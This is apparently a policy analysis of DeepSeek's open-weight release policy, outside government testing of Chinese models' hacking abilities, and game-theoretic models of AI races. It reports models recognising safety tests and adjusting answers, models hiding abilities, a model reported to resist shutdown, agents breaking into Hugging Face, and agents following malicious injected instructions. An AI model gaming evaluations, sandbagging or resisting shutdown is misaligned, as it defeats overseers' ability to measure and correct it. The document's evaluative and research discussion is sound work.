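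The policy would probably not have stopped DeepSeek from releasing its latest flagship. Concordia AI found that the August version of V4 Pro was below the strongest open-weight models in all five areas it tested, which would put it in L1. The tiers also move as other companies release stronger models. If Moonshot published the weights of a model that was excellent at hacking, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one under L1, even if the same model would have been L3 a year earlier. This makes sense if all that matters is how much danger one more model adds. But if several companies followed the same rule, each could wait for another to go first, and then all of them could release models that none would have released alone.

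### Whether DeepSeek depends on American results

To decide whether a model is L3, DeepSeek has to know how dangerous the frontier models are. It has not said publicly which models it uses for comparison or where it gets their scores. It could take the scores from American system cards, but it could also test the models itself or pay someone else to test them. Concordia, for instance, ran its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its comparison did not depend on OpenAI's published scores.

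This alternative works poorly where American companies block risky requests or restrict access. Imagine that a new DeepSeek model scores 70% on a hacking test. The best American model scores 85% with its safeguards off, according to its published card, but only 60% when DeepSeek tests it through an ordinary account, because the safeguards interfere. If DeepSeek used the published score, its own model would be L2, and the committee could approve an open release. Using the 60% score would make the model L3, and DeepSeek could not release the weights without demonstrating a safety margin.

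Published American results could therefore make DeepSeek's policy more accurate but also more permissive. This is awkward for defenders of disclosure, who usually assume that a reference level encourages caution. How much it matters depends on whether DeepSeek counts restricted models such as Mythos as part of the frontier. 刘 sets the upper reference level at frontier models in "controlled channels", which could mean only models on general sale or all models that stay under their developer's control.

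DeepSeek promises to release a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. According to 程, each card will list the risk areas the company evaluated, summarise the results, including those of outside testers, and give the reasons for releasing the model. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, American developers will get regular information in return for theirs.

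DeepSeek could still publish a vague summary, saying only that a model "remains below the frontier in all four areas", and arguably meet its own policy without giving any figures. It has promised to record the safety margin that would justify releasing an L3 model, but only internally. But now that DeepSeek has said it evaluates every release, readers who find no results in a card can reasonably suspect that it broke its policy or dislikes what it found. That removes one obstacle to the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, though customers would still have to care about safety.

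### Other explanations for the change

European regulation explains the form of DeepSeek's policy better than the example of American developers does. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) groups its tests under the four systemic risks that the EU's code of practice prioritises: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. DeepSeek's four areas are almost the same, except that they leave out radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks give a prominent place to AI that speeds up AI research, but DeepSeek has no separate category for it.

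Other details also suggest European influence. DeepSeek uses the European term "systemic risk", and it published its document as a summary of a policy, which the code allows signatories to do. The code also calls for risk tiers and a safety margin. The policy appeared only four months after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers. The EU's AI Office selected Concordia AI as one of twenty organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators, which would make Concordia a sensible choice for a company with European regulators in mind.

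The evidence for a Chinese template is equally good. Tse and colleagues list five benefits of open weights: faster research, economic innovation, transparency, local control of data, and defences that reduce dependence on a single point of failure. DeepSeek lists the same five in the same order and in nearly the same words, as 程's account of the policy shows. Most likely, DeepSeek's staff had read the framework by Concordia and Z.ai, or Concordia influenced both documents. Western practice may still have reached DeepSeek indirectly, through Concordia, but there is no evidence that the company worked directly from an American card.

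The incidents of summer 2026 may have given Chinese developers a reason to act. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, during a cyber evaluation. In November the Chinese government warned that advanced models were showing "signs of escaping human control", according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). A Chinese company could have responded to these events without caring what American developers normally publish. But the incidents are still partly connected to disclosure, because much of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face attack comes from reports by OpenAI and the testers it worked with.

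American announcements at the end of November probably had little effect on the content of DeepSeek's policy. Both 程 and 刘 mention that OpenAI and Anthropic had just taken steps to slow their work. Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself. DeepSeek could have timed its publication to follow this news, but it is unlikely to have written a twelve-page policy and set up a committee in the few days after Amodei's proposal.

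Talks between Washington and Beijing are a weaker explanation. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said before the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the two countries would share methods for evaluating advanced models. dnoticias.pt reports that neither side mentioned the plan in its statements afterwards. Even if the countries share methods, officials could do so privately, without any company publishing a result.

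Chinese policy could matter more than American disclosure. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, in a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, urged support for open source but also warned about the technology. Beijing has since drafted export controls, which could threaten DeepSeek's practice of releasing models worldwide if the final rules covered model weights. A company facing such rules would have good reason to show officials that it can decide for itself which models are safe to release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese AI policy had already shifted once, after DeepSeek's R1, as leaders gained confidence in their developers. Closer scrutiny of strong models would be a natural next step, whatever American companies published.

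DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to adopt the policy. The L3 restriction applies to weights, so the company could keep its most capable model closed on safety grounds and still sell access to it if it considered the remaining risk acceptable. Outside tests and a written policy may also reassure large customers and investors. 刘's outlet, Yicai, asked in a headline on 19 November whether DeepSeek had completed a very large fundraising round with 31 investors. The company might therefore have adopted the policy even without safety concerns, though this is not evidence that its concerns are insincere.

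Some Chinese officials and commentators see commercial motives on the American side. Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA* reports that in early autumn Beijing accused Anthropic of alarmism meant to push Chinese companies out of the AI race. The charge has some plausibility, because Anthropic calls for tighter controls on chips for China while warning about the dangers of AI. Such a charge would make a Chinese developer reluctant to say that it had followed Anthropic's example. DeepSeek attributes its policy to a growing body of research on the risks of advanced models, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, but one would expect it to say that whether or not American cards had influenced it.

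The November warning shows that Chinese officials have reached similar conclusions about the risks despite suspicion of Anthropic's motives. Tests by Concordia and Fangcun may persuade people in Beijing who would dismiss the same findings from an American developer. If so, American disclosure spreads best when Chinese organisations use the disclosed methods to produce their own results.

### Telling imitation from regulation

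The two explanations overlap, because regulators also learn from companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before the EU wrote its code, and the code turned much of what they did voluntarily into commitments. DeepSeek could therefore be complying with a European rule that exists partly because of American practice. If so, the early American frameworks contributed to disclosure in China, but its survival there would not necessarily depend on American companies continuing to publish precise test results, because the law would sustain it.

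Comparing Chinese developers would help to distinguish the effects of regulation from those of imitation. If regulation is the cause, companies that offer advanced models in Europe should publish much more than those that sell only in China. If imitation matters, disclosure should also spread among companies with no European business, and their reports should include tests that first appeared in American cards. Internal drafts of DeepSeek's policy from before the European code appeared in July 2025 would count against regulation as the main cause, while correspondence with the AI Office about the policy's contents would count in favour.

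Disclosure beyond what any regulator requires would be the clearest sign that something other than regulation motivates it. Neither European nor Chinese rules seem to have required Moonshot to publish the 90.5% score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its disclosure is better evidence that the practice is spreading than DeepSeek's policy is. However, Moonshot may simply have wanted to advertise a capable model. Unflattering results on biology or loss of control would be harder to explain as advertising. DeepSeek will have to decide whether to publish any such results when it writes the model card for its next major release.

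## What outsiders can measure in Chinese models

American and British researchers can test Chinese models without waiting for system cards, because most leading Chinese developers release their models' weights. These tests can supply many of the results that the developers left out. American testers have an advantage, since no Chinese institute can download Claude Mythos Preview and test it. But that advantage will last only as long as Chinese companies keep releasing their best models, and some have begun to release less.

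### Testing with the weights in hand

CAISI, the American government's testing body, evaluated GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers and sent no queries to Z.ai. They also reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks, which made a fault in their set-up unlikely.

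CAISI also keeps its test questions secret from Z.ai by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. One of the tests, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI has not published the tasks, because a developer that saw them could train its next model on them.

CAISI needed help from Anthropic and OpenAI to test three closed models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with their outer safeguards switched off. An open model that someone runs at home has no outer safeguards. It keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that users can strip safeguards from an open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

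CAISI chose not to test a version of GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than CAISI did. The difference is probably small for hacking, because GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building attacks on software.

### What the testers found

In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work.

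CAISI next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the same as DeepSeek's V3.1 and far below GPT-5's 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, it scored 50.5% compared with 36.7% for V3.1, but GPT-5 and the older Opus 4 were well ahead.

For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months behind the American frontier. It borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*. The model's chance of solving the task is:

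*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of all the models on all the tasks. It converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro.

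DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI found a larger gap, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference. In mathematics, where CAISI used public questions, V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models. On PortBench it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Independent testing can correct a developer's claims, which a system card cannot do by itself.

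CAISI is not neutral, however. When it published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that a private index shows a roughly constant gap between the two countries, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. Sceptics can download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests, but they have to trust CAISI's PortBench results.

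In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with older closed models on hacking alone. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from work suited to a technically minded beginner to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

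UK AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was released.

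UK AISI summarised these results as a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. DeepSeek's model was further behind than that on the simulated network, but UK AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from a small number of simulations. It also thinks it slightly underestimated both open models, since it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

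A lag of this kind measures the age of the equivalent American model, not how long a Chinese developer will take to match the newest one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances, and UK AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. For example, V4 Pro could be five months behind by this measure and still need a year to match Mythos Preview.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the two institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

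On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models 28.5. These averages probably understate how much of the attack remained because, as TechInformed notes, later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not extend to a well-protected company.

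This is the kind of finding a system card would report, but two governments obtained it without a card from Moonshot. Moonshot could read it too, and Chinese developers can also learn about American models from outside tests. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes scores for Mythos Preview with its outer safeguards off, so Z.ai could learn from an American government document that its model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. That comparison would have been available to Z.ai even if Anthropic had published shorter system cards.

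### A broader assessment, and what is still missing

Most of these tests concern hacking and general ability. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is broader, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, military use, censorship, surveillance, espionage and economic dependence on Chinese models. Remler assesses seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai).

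Remler argues that American officials should focus more on what Chinese models can do and less on how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a hacking campaign by itself is dangerous even if an American model could run a better one. He thinks rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. By his reasoning, open weights are a useful source of information because testers can use them to check whether a model has reached a particular level of danger, which they can't learn from its lag in months.

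Part of the assessment reuses other people's measurements. For example, Remler's claim that DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions comes from CAISI's 2025 evaluation. According to a Chinese digest of the report, Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), Chinese models trailed American ones by three to 12 months, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology knowledge, above a human average of 22.6%.

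Outsiders have published little about biology. Remler's report, which gives the virology score, came out when R1 was almost a year and a half old. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures the model's willingness to help, not how much an attacker would gain. Anthropic's cards include trials in which people work on biological problems with the model's help. Anyone with the weights could run such a trial on GLM-5.2, but it would take biologists, volunteers and weeks of work.

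Weights also reveal little about the company that made them. A tester cannot tell from the weights whether Z.ai ran its own safety tests, who approved the release or how the company monitors its staff's use of the model. Above all, outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses internally but has not released. American developers disclose some of this information.

### Late results

CAISI and UK AISI usually start work on a Chinese model the day it becomes available, when everyone else does. Their findings can help a bank choose a model or persuade a power company to fix its software, but the findings come too late to affect the developer's decision to release the weights.

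| Model | Released | Outside results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About eight months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | A month at most |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 or later | At least 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 (without weights) | 23 July 2026 | Seven days |

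Some of the delay comes after testing is finished. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, but the published document includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so it was published at least nine days later. Remler had complained about such delays in June. By then the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release and after CAISI had finished the technical work.

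He proposes that the department publish an assessment of the national security risks of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. CAISI could probably produce benchmark scores in that time if it had servers ready and a fixed list of automated tests, though the Kimi K3 assessment took a week and covered only two hacking tests. It could not run a trial with human participants in three days. A rushed result could also mislead people, since a badly configured model scores lower than it should. Publishing a short report first and a full one a few weeks later would avoid most of the problem, as long as readers treated the first as provisional.

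Even 72 hours is too slow to inform the developer's decision. Staged releases give outside testers a better chance to do so. Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the two institutes reported their results four days before that date. Z.ai also waited two weeks before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. During such a gap, testers can warn the developer or the public while the developer can still change its plans, though it has no obligation to listen.

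The institutes tested K3 before its weights were out, and the way the model was hosted allowed them to run only some of their usual tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

### Models that recognise tests

Some Chinese models can tell when someone is testing them. Neo Research, the Singapore laboratory that estimated V4 Pro's lag in hacking, reported this in June 2026. It used a version of a test by Anthropic, which puts a model in fictional situations where its goals or its continued operation are under threat. The Next Web reports how often each model recognised the situation as a test and adjusted its answers:

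| Model | Score for recognising tests |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had scored close to zero only a few months earlier. V4 Pro's low score is not reassuring either. Neo Research attributed it to weak reasoning, since the model sometimes noted that a scenario was probably fictional but did not consistently act on this. If that is right, DeepSeek's later models will recognise tests more often as they improve.

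A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well in the test but badly in ordinary use, so a low rate of resisting shutdown, for instance, could be misleading. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser. It could deliberately fail to produce one, though, and researchers have caught Western models hiding their abilities in this way, so a poor score is less trustworthy than a good one.

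System cards have the same weakness, since an Anthropic model scored highest in Neo Research's test. Open weights help outsiders partly address it by letting them check the model's reasoning, which American companies mostly hide from ordinary customers, for signs that the model has recognized the test. UK AISI has a team for this type of research, some of which requires access to the weights.

Neo Research's study also bears on whether American developers gain anything from what they publish. The Singapore laboratory used a test devised by Anthropic to study models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which gave Anthropic information about those models without the three companies disclosing anything.

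### If Chinese developers stop releasing weights

In November 2026 the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. This is a significant loss to outside testers because Qwen is one of the world's most downloaded families of open models. Other Chinese developers may also withhold weights. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading". DeepSeek's own policy would bar it from releasing a frontier model's weights unless it could show a margin of safety.

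Testers could still query a closed Qwen model if Alibaba sold access to it abroad. They would face much the same obstacles as a Chinese laboratory with an Anthropic account. Alibaba could also change the model between tests, and it would see every question. If CAISI sent PortBench to Alibaba's servers, it would risk making the test less useful for later models. If Beijing barred overseas access, foreign testers could not query the model at all.

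Outside tests can lose some of their value even when a model's weights are open. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This makes the released models safer, but an American who downloads Hy4 can measure only the weakened version, not the original. For K3.1 Pro, outsiders know the higher figure from before the reduction only because Moonshot chose to publish it.

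These changes would distort comparisons between the two countries, because companies have most reason to withhold their strongest models. Suppose a Chinese developer's best model is four months behind the American frontier, but the company keeps it closed and releases the weights of one that is ten months behind. CAISI would correctly measure the open model's lag at ten months, and officials might conclude that America's lead had more than doubled. Better outside tests of open models might make people more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

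The critics' complaint about one-way information would then be much stronger. For GLM-5.2, American and British institutes could make up for most of Z.ai's silence about hacking, and they learned more about the model than any Chinese institute could learn about Mythos Preview. For a closed Qwen model, they would depend on what Alibaba published, testers it admitted and intelligence agencies. Remler also wants the Department of Energy to test advanced Chinese models in a classified programme. The department would need the weights for this, because it could not send secret test questions to a company in Hangzhou.

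## How a rival may act once it knows where it stands

A system card can show a Chinese developer how far it trails an American model that it cannot test. This could make the world more dangerous, as critics tend to assume, or it could make it safer. A laboratory that learns it is a few weeks behind may drop safety tests to get in front, while one that learns it is a year behind may see nothing to gain by dropping them. Researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models, in which the outcome depends largely on what the rival believed before it read the report.

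### A race in which precautions cost speed

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

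A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. The teams do not care who wins when *e* is 0, but by the time it reaches 1 they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and *µ* equally likely. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning all precautions, so ability usually decides the race when *µ* is high, while recklessness often does when it is low. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium under three conditions. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

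If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, which is *µ*/(*en*) or 1, whichever is lower. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones mostly don't. The result is then dangerous only if the winner is weak, which can happen only if every team is weak.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the best two teams, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to lower its own to just under *s* − Δ. Its payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With *e* = 1, the leader runs a 10% risk of disaster if it is 0.9 ahead and a 70% risk if it is 0.3 ahead.

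The table applies the model's formulas to three settings.

| Setting | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but a Chinese laboratory knows how good its own models are, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Public knowledge raises the risk from 33% to 42% between two bitter enemies in a contest of ability, but lowers it from 78% to 67% between milder rivals in a contest that rewards recklessness.

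### When luck matters

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states choose their safety levels as before, and each has a net performance, *k*, equal to its capability minus its safety level. State 1 wins with probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))

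Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning the race. At *m* = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time, and at *m* = 50 it wins more than 99% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and his co-authors.

Their main result is that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners helps so little that even close rivals keep most of their precautions, and the reduced competition between distant rivals outweighs the added risk from close ones. In a simulation with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous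 than private knowledge once *m* passes 6.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high values with technologies that build on existing ones and with the last stages of a race, and low values with new fields. Developers now improve language models fairly steadily by adding computing power and training, so AI fits the description of a decisive race better than it did in 2023, which favours the critics. But a Chinese laboratory with far fewer chips may still depend on a lucky research idea to get ahead.

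The paper gives historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the United States Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. Reliable information might have calmed the Americans, who built missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when they discovered their mistake, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

The launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority because his government underestimated Soviet progress. After the launch he pushed the programme forward, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later. These cases, chosen to illustrate the model, show that both reactions can happen but not which is more common.

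Both models assume that the rivals all know each other's capabilities or that none of them do, so neither covers a race in which only one side is informed. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to future research. When everything is public in the older model, the disaster usually comes from a leader that cuts its precautions because it can see a rival close behind. An American system card informs a Chinese developer about the leader without telling the leader anything about the Chinese developer. The warning about public knowledge, which matters to the critics' case, therefore does not carry over directly to unilateral disclosure.

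### An illustration with one informed side

A simpler example, with invented numbers, isolates the effect on the trailing developer. Skipping its safety tests brings the developer an expected loss of 0.2, but wins it a prize worth 1 if the race is close. The developer believes the race is close with probability *p*. Without a report from the leader, it skips the tests whenever *p* is higher than 0.2. With a report, it knows whether the race is close and skips the tests only if it is.

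| *p* | Chance of skipping without the report | Chance of skipping with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 95% |

At *p* = 0.1, the developer would have run its tests without the report because it thought it was too far behind to compete. The report does harm in the one case in ten where the race is close, because the developer then skips the tests. At *p* = 0.4, the developer would have skipped its tests without the report because it feared a close race. With the report, it skips them only if the race is close, so the report does good in the other six cases out of ten.

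The rows for 0.01 and 0.95 show why it matters how much a developer learns that it didn't already know. A developer that was already nearly sure of its position changes its behaviour very little.

The developer gains from the report in every row. Its expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.08 at *p* = 0.1, and from 0.2 to 0.32 at *p* = 0.4. So a rival's eagerness to read American system cards is not evidence that the cards make anyone else less safe.

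How much good or harm a report can do also depends on how much a developer loses by skipping tests. If that loss is 0.2, a report can raise the chance of skipping by at most 20 percentage points but can lower it by up to 80. If the loss is 0.7, these limits are 70 and 30. A developer that expects to lose a lot by skipping tests, because of strict regulators or nervous customers, is already less likely to skip them, so news of a close race can do more harm.

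### More rivals and more prizes

The illustration has one leader and one follower, but a Chinese developer also competes with other Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg Intelligence report, describes a price war in a domestic market with more than 1,100 large language models. DeepSeek cannot learn from Anthropic's system card how close Moonshot is. If DeepSeek skips tests because it fears losing customers to Moonshot, it will do so whatever it learns about Anthropic.

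The calculation with five teams supports the same conclusion. Going from two teams to five raises the risk under public knowledge from 42% to 67%, but with five teams the risk is almost the same whether capabilities are public or private. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of competitors, firms in its model race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

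Most AI companies also earn money from models that are not the best in the world. Suppose an earlier release in the illustration brings in sales worth 0.3 even when the race is not close. That exceeds the loss from skipping the tests, so the developer skips them in every case, and the report does not affect its decision.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single prize with continuing profits. Two firms advance a technology that may destroy the whole industry, and each can stop for good at any time. When the danger is low, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the danger is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. In that case, it needs to know whether its rival has stopped, and the longer firms take to learn this, the further both push the technology.

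However, if each firm suspects that the other might never stop, quick detection may lead both to keep going, since each loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. In any case, a system card gives little indication of whether a developer is now slowing down, because it describes a finished model, often months after the developer first had it.

### Copying the leader

A developer that is far behind may copy the leader, if it can, instead of racing or giving up. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the FBI and two other American security agencies said on 8 September that Chinese developers had extracted abilities from advanced American models through aggressive distillation. A card that reveals a large lead may therefore draw a rival's attention to what is worth copying instead of discouraging the rival. Similarly,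 spying probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two in the race for the atomic bomb, according to a historical study that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

A laboratory that saves six months by distilling a competitor's model could spend one of those months on safety testing and still save five. But distilling the model also brings it closer to the leader, and in both formal models, races are dangerous when they are close and the competitors are enemies.

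### Warnings in the same report

In both models, rivals already understand how dangerous the technology is, but a real system card may change a rival's view of the danger as well as of the lead. Suppose the warnings in a report raise the expected loss from skipping tests in the illustration from 0.2 to 0.5. At *p* = 0.4, a developer that read only the warnings would stop skipping tests altogether, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. A developer that also learned the lead would still skip them whenever the race was close, which is 40% of the time. The full report would be better than silence but worse than the warnings alone.

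It is hard to describe a model's dangers without revealing its capabilities, and so showing a rival where it stands. Anthropic's count of the software flaws that Mythos 5.2 could rediscover, for example, is both a warning and a measure of Anthropic's lead. A vaguer warning would reveal less, but a Chinese reader who suspects Anthropic of alarmism would have less reason to believe it.

People may also respond less to danger than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also added to the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending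 on the group. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

The other player's behavior had a clearer effect. In an analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Being behind also encouraged unsafe play. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, though this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns are weaker evidence than a planned test would provide.

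If real developers behave like these players, the illustration is too optimistic about how a rival will act when it learns it is behind. But no player could fall hopelessly behind early in the game. After five rounds, a player who had always been safe was 2.5 steps behind one who had always been unsafe. The experiment is therefore better evidence about close races than distant ones. Its risks also fell on the individual player, whereas a disaster with AI could harm everyone.

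A very hostile rival might take risks even from far behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models technology races between states, finds that a trailing state that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. News of a large lead is therefore more likely to calm a company that wants profits than a government that fears domination.

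### A leader that reacts

The illustration also assumes that the leader's behaviour is fixed, although an American developer with a comfortable lead could slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the best model gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits.

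In a cautious pattern called pacing, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. Firms that are level hold back together, unless they are already too far beyond what is safe.

If two equally advanced firms are at the edge of safety, both do at least as well by pacing as by racing forever when the danger is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Here *g* is the speed of safety research relative to full-speed development, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If profits would grow by 30% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the threshold is 15%, or roughly a one-in-seven chance of disaster each year. That is alarmingly high, partly because the firms in the model care only about their own profits. Racing can continue even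 above this threshold, because each firm may expect the other to race. It stops being an equilibrium only when the danger is higher still.

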